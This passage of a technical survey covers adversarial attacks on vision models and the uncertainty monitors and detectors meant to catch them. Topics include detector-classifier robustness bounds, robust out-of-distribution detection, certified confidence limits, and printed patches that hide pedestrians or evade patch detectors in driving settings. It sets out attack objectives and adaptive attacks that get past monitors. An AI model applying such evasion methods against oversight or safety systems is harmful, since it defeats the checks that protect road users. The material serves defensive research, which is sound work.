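The detector accepts only correct labels within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is correct. A detector that withstands changes of 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

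The classifier is slow because it has to search for accepted images near the input. Each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to nine whole-number settings within 4/255 of its current one, so there can be as many as $9^{3072}$ images to search. Gradient descent would be faster but might miss the accepted images, and then the guarantee would no longer hold.

A similar construction works in the other direction, turning a classifier that withstands $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that withstands $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input within $\epsilon/2$ of an image that the classifier labels differently, so it also rejects harmless images close to a class boundary. Ignoring computing time, the option to reject lets a model withstand perturbations about twice as large.

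Tramèr used this as a quick check on the published claims for 14 detectors, comparing the accuracy implied by each detector's results at $\epsilon$ with that of the best known classifiers at $\epsilon/2$. For 12 of them, the implied accuracy was well above the state of the art. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% accuracy, compared with 30% for the best classifier. The detector of Feinman and colleagues, which combined dropout variance with density, implied at least 43%, compared with 36%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

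The check can't prove that a detector is broken, because a slow but very robust classifier might exist, and then a strong detector could too. Tramèr doubts that extra computation at run time would produce such a classifier, because the evidence so far suggests that a lack of training data, rather than of computation, limits robustness.

The proof does not carry over to patches because it needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, does not obey it. Suppose an attacker puts a small patch in the top left corner of an image, and the search then changes a small region at the bottom right. The final image differs from the original in two regions, and no single small patch could cover both, so even a perfect detector of single patches might accept the image with a wrong label. The theorem therefore gives no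 reason to expect patch detection to be either easy or as hard as classifying patched images. It also assumes that every image has a correct label, which leaves out objects that belong to none of the network's classes.

### Adversarial training and the range of uncertainty

If a monitor needs something close to a robust classifier, the best method for training one is the natural place to start. Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images:

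$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is the attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda et al. report that this training also stabilises the uncertainty estimate, although its loss contains no uncertainty term. They measure the uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach for an image within the perturbation budget. An overconfidence attack aims for the lowest entropy.

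Their theory covers tasks with two classes. Let $z$ be the true probability of the first class for a given image, and let $\beta$ be how far an attacker can move the network's output. Ordinary training does best when the network outputs $z$. Adversarial training does best at

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

which is closer to one half. If $z$ is 0.95 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the best output is 0.77, and the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.54 nats. The network is less confident to begin with, so an attacker has further to go to make it look certain. Raising the uncertainty gets harder too, because a robust classifier keeps attacked images away from the class boundary, where entropy peaks.

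The argument about raising uncertainty is the stronger of the two. A higher starting entropy doesn't limit how far entropy can fall. Ledda and colleagues concede that resistance to label changes doesn't settle whether an attack can lower entropy, because the points of lowest entropy do not lie on the boundary. They offer the theory as a guide for research.

The experiments used 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection. Each attack ran 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 images per dataset, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows a selection, with accuracy under attack taken from RobustBench and the span given in nats.

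| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Mean span |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, narrowest reliable span | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, most accurate under attack | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, least accurate under attack | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, widest span | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, narrowest span | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.35 |
| ImageNet, widest span | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.27 |

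Entropy can range from 0 to 2.30 nats with ten classes and from 0 to 6.91 nats with a thousand, so on average the attacker controlled between 15% and 40% of the scale. Another CIFAR-10 network had a span of only 0.15, but the attack probably relied on misleading gradients, and Ledda and colleagues mark the figure as unreliable. The robustness of a network's labels was only loosely related to the stability of its uncertainty estimate. On CIFAR-10, the network with the widest span kept more labels correct under attack than the one with the narrowest.

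After the overconfidence attack, ten of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and four of the eight ImageNet networks were still no more confident, on average, than their accuracy justified. But the worst ImageNet network was overconfident by 28 percentage points.

These results are encouraging but limited. The tables list only adversarially trained networks, so they don't show how much the training narrowed the span. A narrow span is also not enough, since a network that gave every image the same entropy would have a span of zero and be useless to a monitor. The CIFAR-10 network with the narrowest reliable span was one of the least confident on unaltered images. The most accurate CIFAR-10 network still mislabelled 29% of images under attack, and the span doesn't show whether a monitor would have caught those errors. All 23 networks were single classifiers, so the study didn't test disagreement within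 an ensemble.

### Protecting the alarm for unfamiliar objects

Adversarial training helps a network label familiar images correctly when they are attacked. It helps much less with unfamiliar objects, which have no correct label.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked familiar and unfamiliar images together. They lowered the network's confidence on the first and raised it on the second, with changes of only 1/255. They compared several ways of training the network. Outlier exposure shows it a large collection of unrelated images and teaches it to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for them. ALOE, their own method, applies outlier exposure to attacked versions of the unrelated images and adds adversarial training on the familiar ones:

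$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \big[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big] \; + \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is an unrelated image, and the second term is smallest when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that a monitor based on softmax confidence missed when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

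| Training | Traffic signs | Traffic signs, attacked | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.1% | 97.6% | 51.7% | 100.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.0% | 25.9% | 4.5% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, familiar images only | 1.5% | 18.0% | 67.0% | 98.4% |
| ALOE | 0.0% | 0.7% | 5.5% | 54.0% |

On traffic signs, adversarial training alone removed most of the damage, and ALOE removed nearly all of it. This is the most promising result here for driving, but the task was easy because the unfamiliar images showed animals, textures, rooms and places rather than other signs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone hardly helped, and ALOE missed more than half of the unfamiliar images under a barely visible change.

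Larger changes to the images undid much of ALOE's gain. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images at 8/255, the area under the curve for ALOE with softmax confidence dropped from 84% to 29%, well below chance. Their own detector, ATD, uses the features of an adversarially trained network to classify images as familiar or unfamiliar. It is trained on artificial outliers from a generator and on real images of both kinds attacked with PGD. ATD scored 94% without an attack, 84% with only the familiar images attacked, 86% with only the unfamiliar ones attacked, and 69% with both attacked.

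They also measured how much attacking only the classifier overstates a detector's robustness. The OSAD detector scored 81% under such an attack and 54% when the attack targeted the detector itself.

Even ATD's 69% depended on the choice of test images. *HALO* reports a comparison on six datasets, with every method trained in the same way and both groups attacked at 8/255. ATD scored 95% on handwritten digits but only 35 to 46% on the other five datasets, perhaps because it had overfitted to the digits. The HALO detector learns to give nearly the same probabilities before and after an attack, for both familiar and unrelated images. It scored between 49% and 77%, with an average of 62%. It was the best method on every dataset except digits, but its average is still much closer to chance than to perfect. Robustness also came with weaker detection when there was no attack. HALO scored 83% at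 telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, while ordinary outlier exposure scored 91%.

A toy example in the same paper shows why robust classification isn't enough. The inputs are points on a plane. Two squares in the middle hold the two classes, and two squares in opposite corners hold outliers. A small network learns to separate the classes and to be uncertain about the outliers. After adversarial training on the two classes only, the network labeled class points correctly under every allowed shift, but some shifts of outlier points made it confident. Training only on attacked outliers protected the outliers but left the class points vulnerable. The network withstood both kinds of attack only after training on both, even though the squares were far enough apart for a perfect solution to exist.

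This is consistent with the steadier uncertainty that Ledda and colleagues found, because the main experiments use different images. Adversarial training constrains the network's output in a small neighbourhood around each training image, and Ledda and colleagues computed their spans on test images of the same kind. The training doesn't directly constrain the output around an unfamiliar object, so any steadiness there is a by-product.

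Adversarial training on familiar images does, however, give some protection against attacks on unfamiliar ones. In the HALO comparison, when only the unfamiliar images were attacked, ordinary outlier exposure scored between 0% and 5%, while adversarial training on familiar images scored between 46% and 67%. Ledda and colleagues found a similar result when they tried to disguise images from ten CIFAR-100 classes as familiar. For five of six adversarially trained networks, the area under the curve fell from about 82% to between 64% and 68% at 8/255. For the sixth, it fell from 84% to 35%. An operator would probably be dissatisfied with all six, because with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, they missed 51 to 70% of the unfamiliar ones before the attack and 69 to 100% after it.

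Protecting a detector of unfamiliar objects from attack does not protect the labels of familiar ones. Chen and colleagues made small changes to CIFAR-10 images to fool the classifier, then ran the detectors on them. The detectors flagged only 4 to 13% of the altered images, compared with 5% of unaltered ones. Chen and colleagues think this is correct, since a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. A vehicle that relied on such a detector would therefore need a separate defence against misclassification.

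### Certified limits on confidence

Every figure so far comes from tests with particular attacks, and a better attack could lower it. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no change within the attacker's budget can push the confidence above a stated value.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, proved two such limits. Far from the training data, their network's predictions are close to uniform over the classes. Around certain images of random noise, its confidence stays below 1.1 times the uniform value (11% with ten classes). PGD found high-confidence images in the same neighbourhoods for other detectors. But noise is a convenient case, and Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, acknowledge that the 2019 method gives no meaningful guarantee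 for images that resemble the training data.

They therefore set out to certify real photographs. Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the interval from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$ and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. At each layer it assumes the worst case for every unit separately. The final intervals are wider than they need to be, but they contain every output that an attacker could cause. If they show that no class's raw score can exceed another's by more than $m$, then

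$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-m}}$$

With ten classes and a maximum lead of 0.97, the confidence can't exceed 22.7%, and the lowest possible confidence is 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the 22.7% limit for a photograph of a chimpanzee shown to a CIFAR-10 network, which has no class for apes. A monitor that rejects everything below 90% confidence would reject every version of that photograph within the budget.

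The budget was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255. That covers the changes of 1/255 that had defeated ordinary detectors in tests by Chen and colleagues and by Fort, but not changes of 8/255, which are about three times the budget. The budget was 0.03, just under 8/255, for networks trained on house numbers, and 0.3 for those trained on digits.

Bitterwolf and colleagues minimised the bounds during training on 50 million unrelated photographs. On CIFAR-10, requiring a low bound for every photograph made the network less confident on familiar images too, so they trained the network in the chimpanzee example to give low bounds for only the easiest 80%. Accuracy on familiar images hardly fell, which is unusual for certified training.

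This certificate covers unfamiliar images and the softmax confidence of a single network, so it doesn't stop an attacker from turning a familiar image into a confident error. Certificates against that kind of joint attack exist, but they cover fewer images. Tramèr cites a certified CIFAR-10 detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues. For 37% of images, it accepts the unaltered image with the right label, and no change of up to 8/255 can produce a wrong answer that it accepts. At 16/255 the share is 32%. For the remaining images, either the detector fails or the proof is too loose to show that it works. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites reaches 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, half the detector's budgets, which closely matches the factor of two in the theorem.

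None of these certificates applies to a printed patch, because its pixels can change by far more than these budgets allow.

### Testing groups of inputs

Tramèr's theorem concerns a detector that judges one input at a time. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a group of recent inputs differs from a reference set of clean ones. The test combines two measures. One compares how widely the inputs spread out in the network's internal feature space. The other adds random noise to each input several times and compares how the features vary in response.

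To set the threshold, the test pools the clean and recent inputs, repeatedly reshuffles them into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the combined measure for each split. It raises the alarm if the real split gives a larger value than 95% of the random ones. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean groups.

The test flagged every group under ordinary PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, even with ten images per group. Zhou and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that raised the classification loss while lowering the test's measure. The table shows the share of fully attacked groups that the test flagged under this adaptive attack, with one row for each measure the attacker targeted.

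| Measure | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| Both combined | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

An attacker who knew the spread measure could therefore mostly evade it in small groups, though it had detected every group under ordinary PGD. The combined test remained much more effective. Suppressing both signals may be harder, but the attack may also have been too weak because it used one search for two aims.

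A patient attacker could also make detection less likely by mixing attacked images with more clean ones. In groups of 50 images under ordinary PGD, the combined test flagged 90% of groups when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% when 20% were. Zhou and colleagues present the test as a supplement to detectors that judge single inputs. They imagine a company that monitors queries to its own model and can slow down a suspicious source or pass its queries to a person.

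On a vehicle, the test would have to work on camera frames. Ten frames take a third of a second at 30 frames per second, so the delay might be tolerable. The 5% limit on false alarms would be harder to maintain, because it assumes that clean inputs are independent draws from the same source as the reference set, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. Driving into a tunnel could also change the features of the whole group and set off the alarm without an attack.

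## 2018 to 2026: printed patches and the object that leaves no uncertainty score

Adversarial patches sit in the scene instead of altering the whole image. For driving, most research on them targets object detectors, the networks that draw a labelled box around each car or pedestrian. Unlike a classifier, a detector can output no box for an object, and a monitor that computes uncertainty for each box then gives no estimate for that object.

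### From thousands of candidates to a few boxes

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, describe how a detector arrives at its boxes. It first produces a long list of candidates. Each candidate $i$ has a box $b_i$, an objectness score $o_i$ for how likely the box is to contain any object, and a score $s_i^c$ for each class $c$. The detector's confidence in the candidate is

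$$p_i = o_i \cdot \max_c s_i^c$$

The detector discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold. Some designs use the class score alone as the confidence, without a separate objectness score. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and removes those that overlap it too much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

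The list of candidates can be very long. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) put it at about 20,000 regions for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. When they tried a printable patch that had fooled image classifiers, Faster R-CNN still recognised every object in their example. They argued that a patch has to influence far more predictions to fool a detector than to fool a classifier.

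### A hidden pedestrian has no score

Suppose a pedestrian's best candidate box has an objectness of 0.95 and a class score of 0.96, which multiply to a confidence of 0.91. The detector reports only boxes with a confidence above 0.3. A patch on the pedestrian's chest lowers the objectness to 0.30, so the confidence falls to 0.29 and the detector no longer reports the box. Cao and colleagues point out that such a box still exists inside the detector.

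If 0.29 is the probability that a pedestrian is there, the entropy is 0.60 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two outcomes. Entropy this high would set off the alarm in a classifier, but a detector drops the candidate, along with the evidence of uncertainty. A hiding attack can therefore stop in the region of high uncertainty, whereas the joint attacks on classifiers had to push an image through that region to a confident wrong answer.

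A monitor that scores only the reported boxes gives no uncertainty score for a missed pedestrian, whether it uses softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble whose members all miss the pedestrian. Only a monitor that scores candidates before the detector discards them could flag the pedestrian. The absence of a box can't serve as an alarm either, because most stretches of road are empty.

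A successful hiding attack is therefore also a joint attack on such a monitor, even though the attacker did not target the uncertainty estimate. If success means that the detector outputs no box for the object, the attack's success rate is also the rate at which the monitor has no score for that object, but many published success rates use a weaker criterion.

### Errors that need a confident box

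An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there, and a misclassification attack makes it report a real object under the wrong label. In both cases the false detection has to pass the detector's threshold, and the monitor can then score it.

Some patches cause a detector to output boxes with very high confidence. Liu and colleagues optimised a patch so that Faster R-CNN would classify it as a television, and placed it in the corner of four images. The detector reported a television there with a confidence of 0.997 in one image and 1.000 in the others, and detected nothing else in view. A monitor based on confidence would accept that box and fail to flag the missed objects.

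Other false boxes have lower confidence scores. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) shows a car that Faster R-CNN labels as a bus with 91% confidence, a person labeled as a teddy bear with 64%, and another labeled as a dog with 41%. A monitor that rejected boxes below 80% would catch the last two. These are single examples, so they are weak evidence of how often a monitor would succeed, and the attack's goal did not require higher confidence.

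In the same study, another attack shifted boxes sideways, so that a car ahead seemed to be in the next lane. Its loss acts on the box's position and leaves the class score alone. A monitor that checks only class probabilities might therefore accept a confident "car" in the wrong place. To detect the error, it would also need an uncertainty estimate for the box's coordinates.

### The patch objective

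Most patch attacks share one mathematical form. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, write it in essentially this way:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathcal{A}(x, \delta, t)), y\big)\Big] + \lambda \, L_{tv}(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $f$ the detector and $y$ the label. The function $\mathcal{A}$ places the patch in image $x$ after a transformation $t$, such as rotation or scaling. In a hiding attack, the detection loss $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the objectness or class confidence that the detector still assigns to the object.

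The average over images makes one patch work in many scenes. The average over transformations, known as expectation over transformation, is meant to keep it working when the camera moves or the light changes. The last term, total variation, penalises the summed differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patterns. Some attacks add a printability penalty for colours a printer cannot reproduce.

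MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, warn that an attack's average performance over many simulated views may improve while the detector still finds the object in the plain camera image. They therefore count an attack as successful only if it works on the plain image.

The choice of detection loss affects whether an object vanishes or merely gets a worse box. If the attack suppresses only the scores, a badly placed box with moderate confidence may take over. In a pilot experiment by Cao and colleagues, reducing only the overlap with the true box didn't hide a person in a single image. They therefore multiply the two, and minimise the largest value among the most confident candidates:

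$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max_i \; o_i \cdot s_i^{\text{person}} \cdot \text{IoU}(b_i, b^*)$$

where $b^*$ is the largest person box in the image, since that person is probably the closest. None of these objectives contains an uncertainty estimate.

### Fewer correct boxes, or no box

Researchers usually measure the damage by average precision, which summarises how many of the real objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct. The mean over all classes is called mAP. A box typically counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5.

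By this measure, the first patches against detectors were highly effective. In a purely digital test, Liu and colleagues pasted a 40-by-40-pixel patch into a corner of each image. Without the patch, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 75.1%, and YOLO, a faster detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass, had 65.7%. Under the untargeted attack, the published results for the 20 classes average 2.9% for Faster R-CNN and 3.4% for YOLO, although the text gives zero for both. A patch optimised on Faster R-CNN also reduced YOLO's mAP to 0.02%, and one optimised on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's to 1.7%.

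Zhu, Su and colleagues got a different result when they reimplemented this attack and tested whether it could hide one particular person. They enlarged the patch until no correctly labelled box overlapped the person. For Faster R-CNN, this took a patch with 97% of the person's area on average. They attribute this to the corner position, from which a small patch can't influence the part of the network that processes the person. A patch can evidently severely lower the mAP of a whole dataset without being a practical way to hide a given pedestrian.

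Cao and colleagues explain how the two measures can give different results. A patch may split one good box into several poor ones, or shrink it to the person's upper body. Average precision counts either case as a miss, although a car would presumably still brake. Their stricter measure counts an image only if at least one person has no box touching them. They optimised a patch on YOLOv2, pasted it onto every person in images from eight other datasets, and compared it with earlier patches and a random pattern.

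| Patch | YOLOv2: average precision | YOLOv2: a person vanished | Faster R-CNN: average precision | Faster R-CNN: a person vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 81.7% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 23.1% |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 76.3% | 21.9% | 74.7% | 31.6% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 20.7% | 67.2% | 53.4% | 26.0% |
| P³A (their own) | 12.8% | 71.3% | 27.0% | 47.5% |

On Faster R-CNN, which none of these attacks had used, T-SEA lowered average precision by 29 points compared with a random pattern but hid people in only 3% more of the images. Most of the damage must have been to boxes the detector still produced, which an uncertainty monitor could have scored. The older AdvPatch lowered average precision much less but hid people slightly more often.

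The random pattern also made the detector miss at least one person in 16 to 23% of images, probably because it covers part of the body and because one missed person in a crowd is enough for the image to count. The optimised pattern therefore adds less than the headline rates suggest.

### Patches for unknown detectors

An attacker who wants to fool a passing car probably doesn't have access to its perception network. Cao and colleagues optimised each patch on one detector, using low-resolution photographs of people, and tested it on seven other detectors with images from seven driving datasets. At least one person went undetected in 45 to 66% of images, depending on which detector they had optimised the patch on. The test was digital, with the patch pasted onto the images.

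They also ran a small test with a printed patch. A phone in a car approaching at about 7 km/h filmed a person standing still and facing the camera, with the patch on their chest. YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast detector, missed the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, over roughly the last four metres. Three earlier patches hid the person for between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds. When the person held a blank sheet instead, the detector's confidence was above 0.9.

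The duration matters because a vehicle can use earlier frames to keep track of a pedestrian when detection fails briefly. But the test covered only one person in one pose, during one approach at walking speed, and ordinary research detectors analysed the video. It shows that a print can keep a pedestrian out of the output for seconds, leaving a monitor with no box to score. It doesn't give a success rate, and it didn't involve production cars.

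Another way to fool unknown detectors is to optimise one patch on several known ones. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and adjusted the weight of each during the optimisation so that neither dominated. On SSD, which they had not optimised against, their patch reduced mAP on a large set of everyday photographs to 32%, compared with 37% for AdvPatch and 52 to 57% for plain white, plain grey and random patches. These tests were digital, and average precision does not show how many objects vanished. The researchers also photographed printed patches outdoors and indoors and reported high success, but they gave only example pictures and no success rate.

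MohajerAnsari and colleagues assume an attacker with even less access, who sees only the detector's boxes and confidences. The attacker tries small changes to the patch and keeps adjusting it in the direction that lowers the confidence in the original object. An attack succeeds if that confidence drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less. In digital tests, it succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. It is hard to judge how many queries the attack needs, because the study gives the median for YOLOv5 as 1,079 in one place and 49 in another.

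An attack counts as successful here if the correct label disappears, even if a wrong one replaces it. In one digital example, a boat became a cat with a confidence of 0.92. The printed patch was much less convincing. In four photographs of bottles with the patch attached, YOLOv5 reported a chair at 0.59, a television at 0.35, and a bottle in the wrong place at 0.41 and 0.81. On clean bottles, its confidence was above 0.90. All four outputs were wrong, but a monitor that flagged everything below 0.85 would have caught them, so none of the four succeeded as a joint attack.

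Most printed patches before 2026 were designed to hide objects. According to the same paper's summary, the 2019 AdvPatch reduced YOLOv2's average precision for people from 100% to 25.5%, and a 2021 attack using a translucent sticker on the camera lens made a detector miss 42.3% of stop signs in a physical test.

### Evading a patch detector as well

A vehicle could carry a second network that looks for patches. As with an uncertainty monitor, an attacker would then have to fool the object detector while keeping another score low, though the two alarms measure different things.

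Zhu, Su and colleagues built such a patch detector from a small image classifier, trained on 500 attacked images and the 500 clean originals. It recognised most existing attacks with an accuracy of around 90%. They then designed a patch to be less conspicuous:

$$\min_{\delta} \; L_{\text{attack}}(x+\delta) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{area}}(\delta) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{texture}}(\delta)$$

The second term keeps the patch small and the third keeps its texture close to that of the image underneath. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ grow during the search, so the patch keeps shrinking and fading as long as the attack still works. The patch detector's accuracy on hidden or mislabelled people fell to between 62.5% and 76.6%, depending on the object detector under attack. Chance is 50%, because half of the test images were clean. Without the texture term, the patch detector's accuracy against the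 Faster R-CNN patches rose from about 73% to 85%.

A detector with 73% accuracy would be too inaccurate to use on a road. If it erred equally often on clean and attacked images, it would raise a false alarm on 27% of clean frames.

The low-detectable patch is only loosely a joint attack, because its optimisation did not use the patch detector. It used small size and matching texture as proxies for what the detector might respond to. An attacker who optimised against the detector's own score could probably do better. The tests were also entirely digital, and a faint texture computed for one image may not work once it is printed and seen from a different viewpoint.

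Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, come closer to a true joint attack, this time as defenders testing their own detector. SpaNN examines the first layer of the object detector, where a patch tends to cause a dense cluster of strong activations. It marks the strong activations at 20 different thresholds, groups them into clusters, and feeds the way the clusters change from one threshold to the next into a small network. On effective attacks with a single patch, its accuracy was 90% on one set of images and 86% on another. The adaptive attacker minimised

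$$\mathcal{L}_a(\delta) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}(\delta) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SpaNN}}(\delta)$$

where the first loss hides people and the second is SpaNN's detection score. They tried seven values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.95, with five patches for each. As $\gamma$ rose, SpaNN caught fewer patches, but the patches lost their power to hide people even faster.

This result is encouraging for the defender, but it may overstate SpaNN's strength for two reasons. The attack used a fixed weighted sum, an approach that Bryniarski and colleagues had found very inefficient. Hard thresholds and clustering also block ordinary gradients, so the attacker needs a smooth approximation of SpaNN, and a poor one would make the detector look stronger than it is. The result also does not carry over directly to uncertainty monitors. A patch needs strong activations to overwhelm the object detector, so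 hiding those activations from SpaNN weakens the attack. The attacker faces no such trade-off with an uncertainty monitor, because a completely hidden pedestrian has no uncertainty score.

### Patch defences under adaptive attack

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 published defences under the same conditions, with 13 attacks, 11 object detectors and 94,000 images. Most of these defences find the patch, cover or repair that part of the image, and run the object detector again. If this works, the detector again outputs a box for the pedestrian, which an uncertainty monitor can score.

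Several defences worked well against attackers who ignored them. The average precision for people was 31% without a defence and about 76% with each of the three best, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard. These figures are averages, and in the worst combination of attack and detector the three reached only 56%, 41% and 47% respectively. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a vehicle. NAPGuard located patches most accurately but did not restore the most detections of people.

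Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences, though Zheng and colleagues show how large the effect was only in a plot. An attacker could easily bypass SAC, which uses a network to mark the patch's pixels. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so a smoother patch evaded it. PAD stayed nearly as effective as before. DIFFender, which repairs the image with a random generative process, resisted better than NutNet.

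Zheng and colleagues say that PAD survived because it relies on a large segmentation model through which it is hard to optimise gradients, and that DIFFender's randomness complicates the attack. Both obstacles make the search harder, but a better loss could remove them, as happened with the dropout detector. The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more reassuring. They look for high pixel entropy and over-strong activations, which seem to be what makes a patch work, so a patch without them is weaker. But the two were among the least effective defences to begin with, at 59% and 57% average precision.

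Some defences fail without any adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues tested their patch against NAPGuard and PAD without optimising it against either. NAPGuard's average precision at finding the patch fell from 99% on familiar photographs to between 43% and 58% on driving images, where pedestrians are small. PAD reduced the share of images in which a person went undetected on two driving datasets but increased it on two others, in one case from 38% to 51%.

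Zheng and colleagues found a further problem with PAD when they photographed 30 printed patches at distances of three to nine metres. PAD often mistook people for patches and removed them. When a defence paints over a pedestrian, the output is empty, just as it is after a successful hiding attack. The patches became less effective with distance, as average precision rose from about 60% to 85%.

Two of the 11 defences have proofs. One, ObjectSeeker, cuts the image along many horizontal and vertical lines and runs the object detector on each part, so that some parts show the pedestrian without the patch. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the number and size of patches, and the computation required rises steeply with each additional patch. Against a single patch from the T-SEA attack, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision from 32% to 69%, while NutNet, which has no proof, reached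 87%.

### When every pixel keeps its score

Unlike a detector, which can omit a pedestrian from its output, a segmentation network labels every pixel. If an attack hides a pedestrian, the network labels those pixels as something else, such as "road" or "building", and each one still has an uncertainty estimate.

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, used this to detect attacks on street scenes. They averaged the entropy and two similar measures over the whole image, added the average probability of each class, and trained a simple classifier to separate clean from attacked images. The training examples came from a single weak attack. One test attack changed the whole image slightly to erase all pedestrians and leave the other labels unchanged. The classifier recognised up to 96.9% of the clean and attacked images correctly,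 although only about 15% of the pixels had wrong labels. This makes hiding attacks much easier to detect than with a monitor that scores only detected boxes, since a hidden object has no box.

The figure is somewhat optimistic because Maag and Fischer chose the best of 40 alarm thresholds after seeing the results. They also tested, again digitally, a patch designed to work from different angles. Detection was good on the network that the patch disrupted badly but weaker on the one it affected less, where entropy rose overall, especially around the patch's edges.

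None of these attacks tried to keep the entropy normal, and Maag and Fischer assume that the attacker either doesn't know about the detector or doesn't attack it. In their examples, some attacks raised the average entropy, while a long-running one lowered it by making the network confidently assign large areas to a few classes. An informed attacker could start by aiming between the two, where the average should look normal. Because every feature is an average over the image, lower entropy on the road could also offset higher entropy where the pedestrian stood. That would be easier with small changes to the whole image than with a patch. Ledda and colleagues had already lowered the entropy of a segmentation network while turning most of the picture into background, though they didn't test this against a detector.

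*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), a follow-up analysis of the same approach, again emphasises that the detector works without information about how the attacker creates the images. However, this does not protect against an attacker who optimises the entropy directly.

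## 2026: a patch optimised against ensemble disagreement

An object detector may still have internal candidate boxes for a stop sign with a patch on it, but a monitor that scores only the reported boxes never examines them. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that examines these candidates. It runs ten slightly different detectors on each frame and looks for places where they disagree about whether an object is there. Wu and colleagues also directly tested a joint attack by attacking their own defence with a patch optimised to hide a stop sign and keep the detectors in agreement. This patch did worse than one that ignored the disagreement, though it is less clear whether this was because the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

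### New detectors for every frame

AdROD starts from a small version of YOLO with ordinary pretrained weights. A second network, called a HyperNetwork, turns a vector of random numbers into changes to those weights, so every new vector produces a new detector. A HyperNetwork that generated all the weights would need 635 million parameters. Wu and colleagues therefore generate only a compact update. For a layer whose weight matrix $\Theta$ has $b$ rows and $a$ columns, the new weights are

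$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{b \times 4}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{4 \times a}$$

For a 256 × 256 layer, $A$ and $B$ together have 2,048 entries, compared with 65,536 in $\Theta$. This reduces the HyperNetwork to about 10 million parameters. It is trained only on clean images, with a loss that penalises correlation between the weights of different generated detectors.

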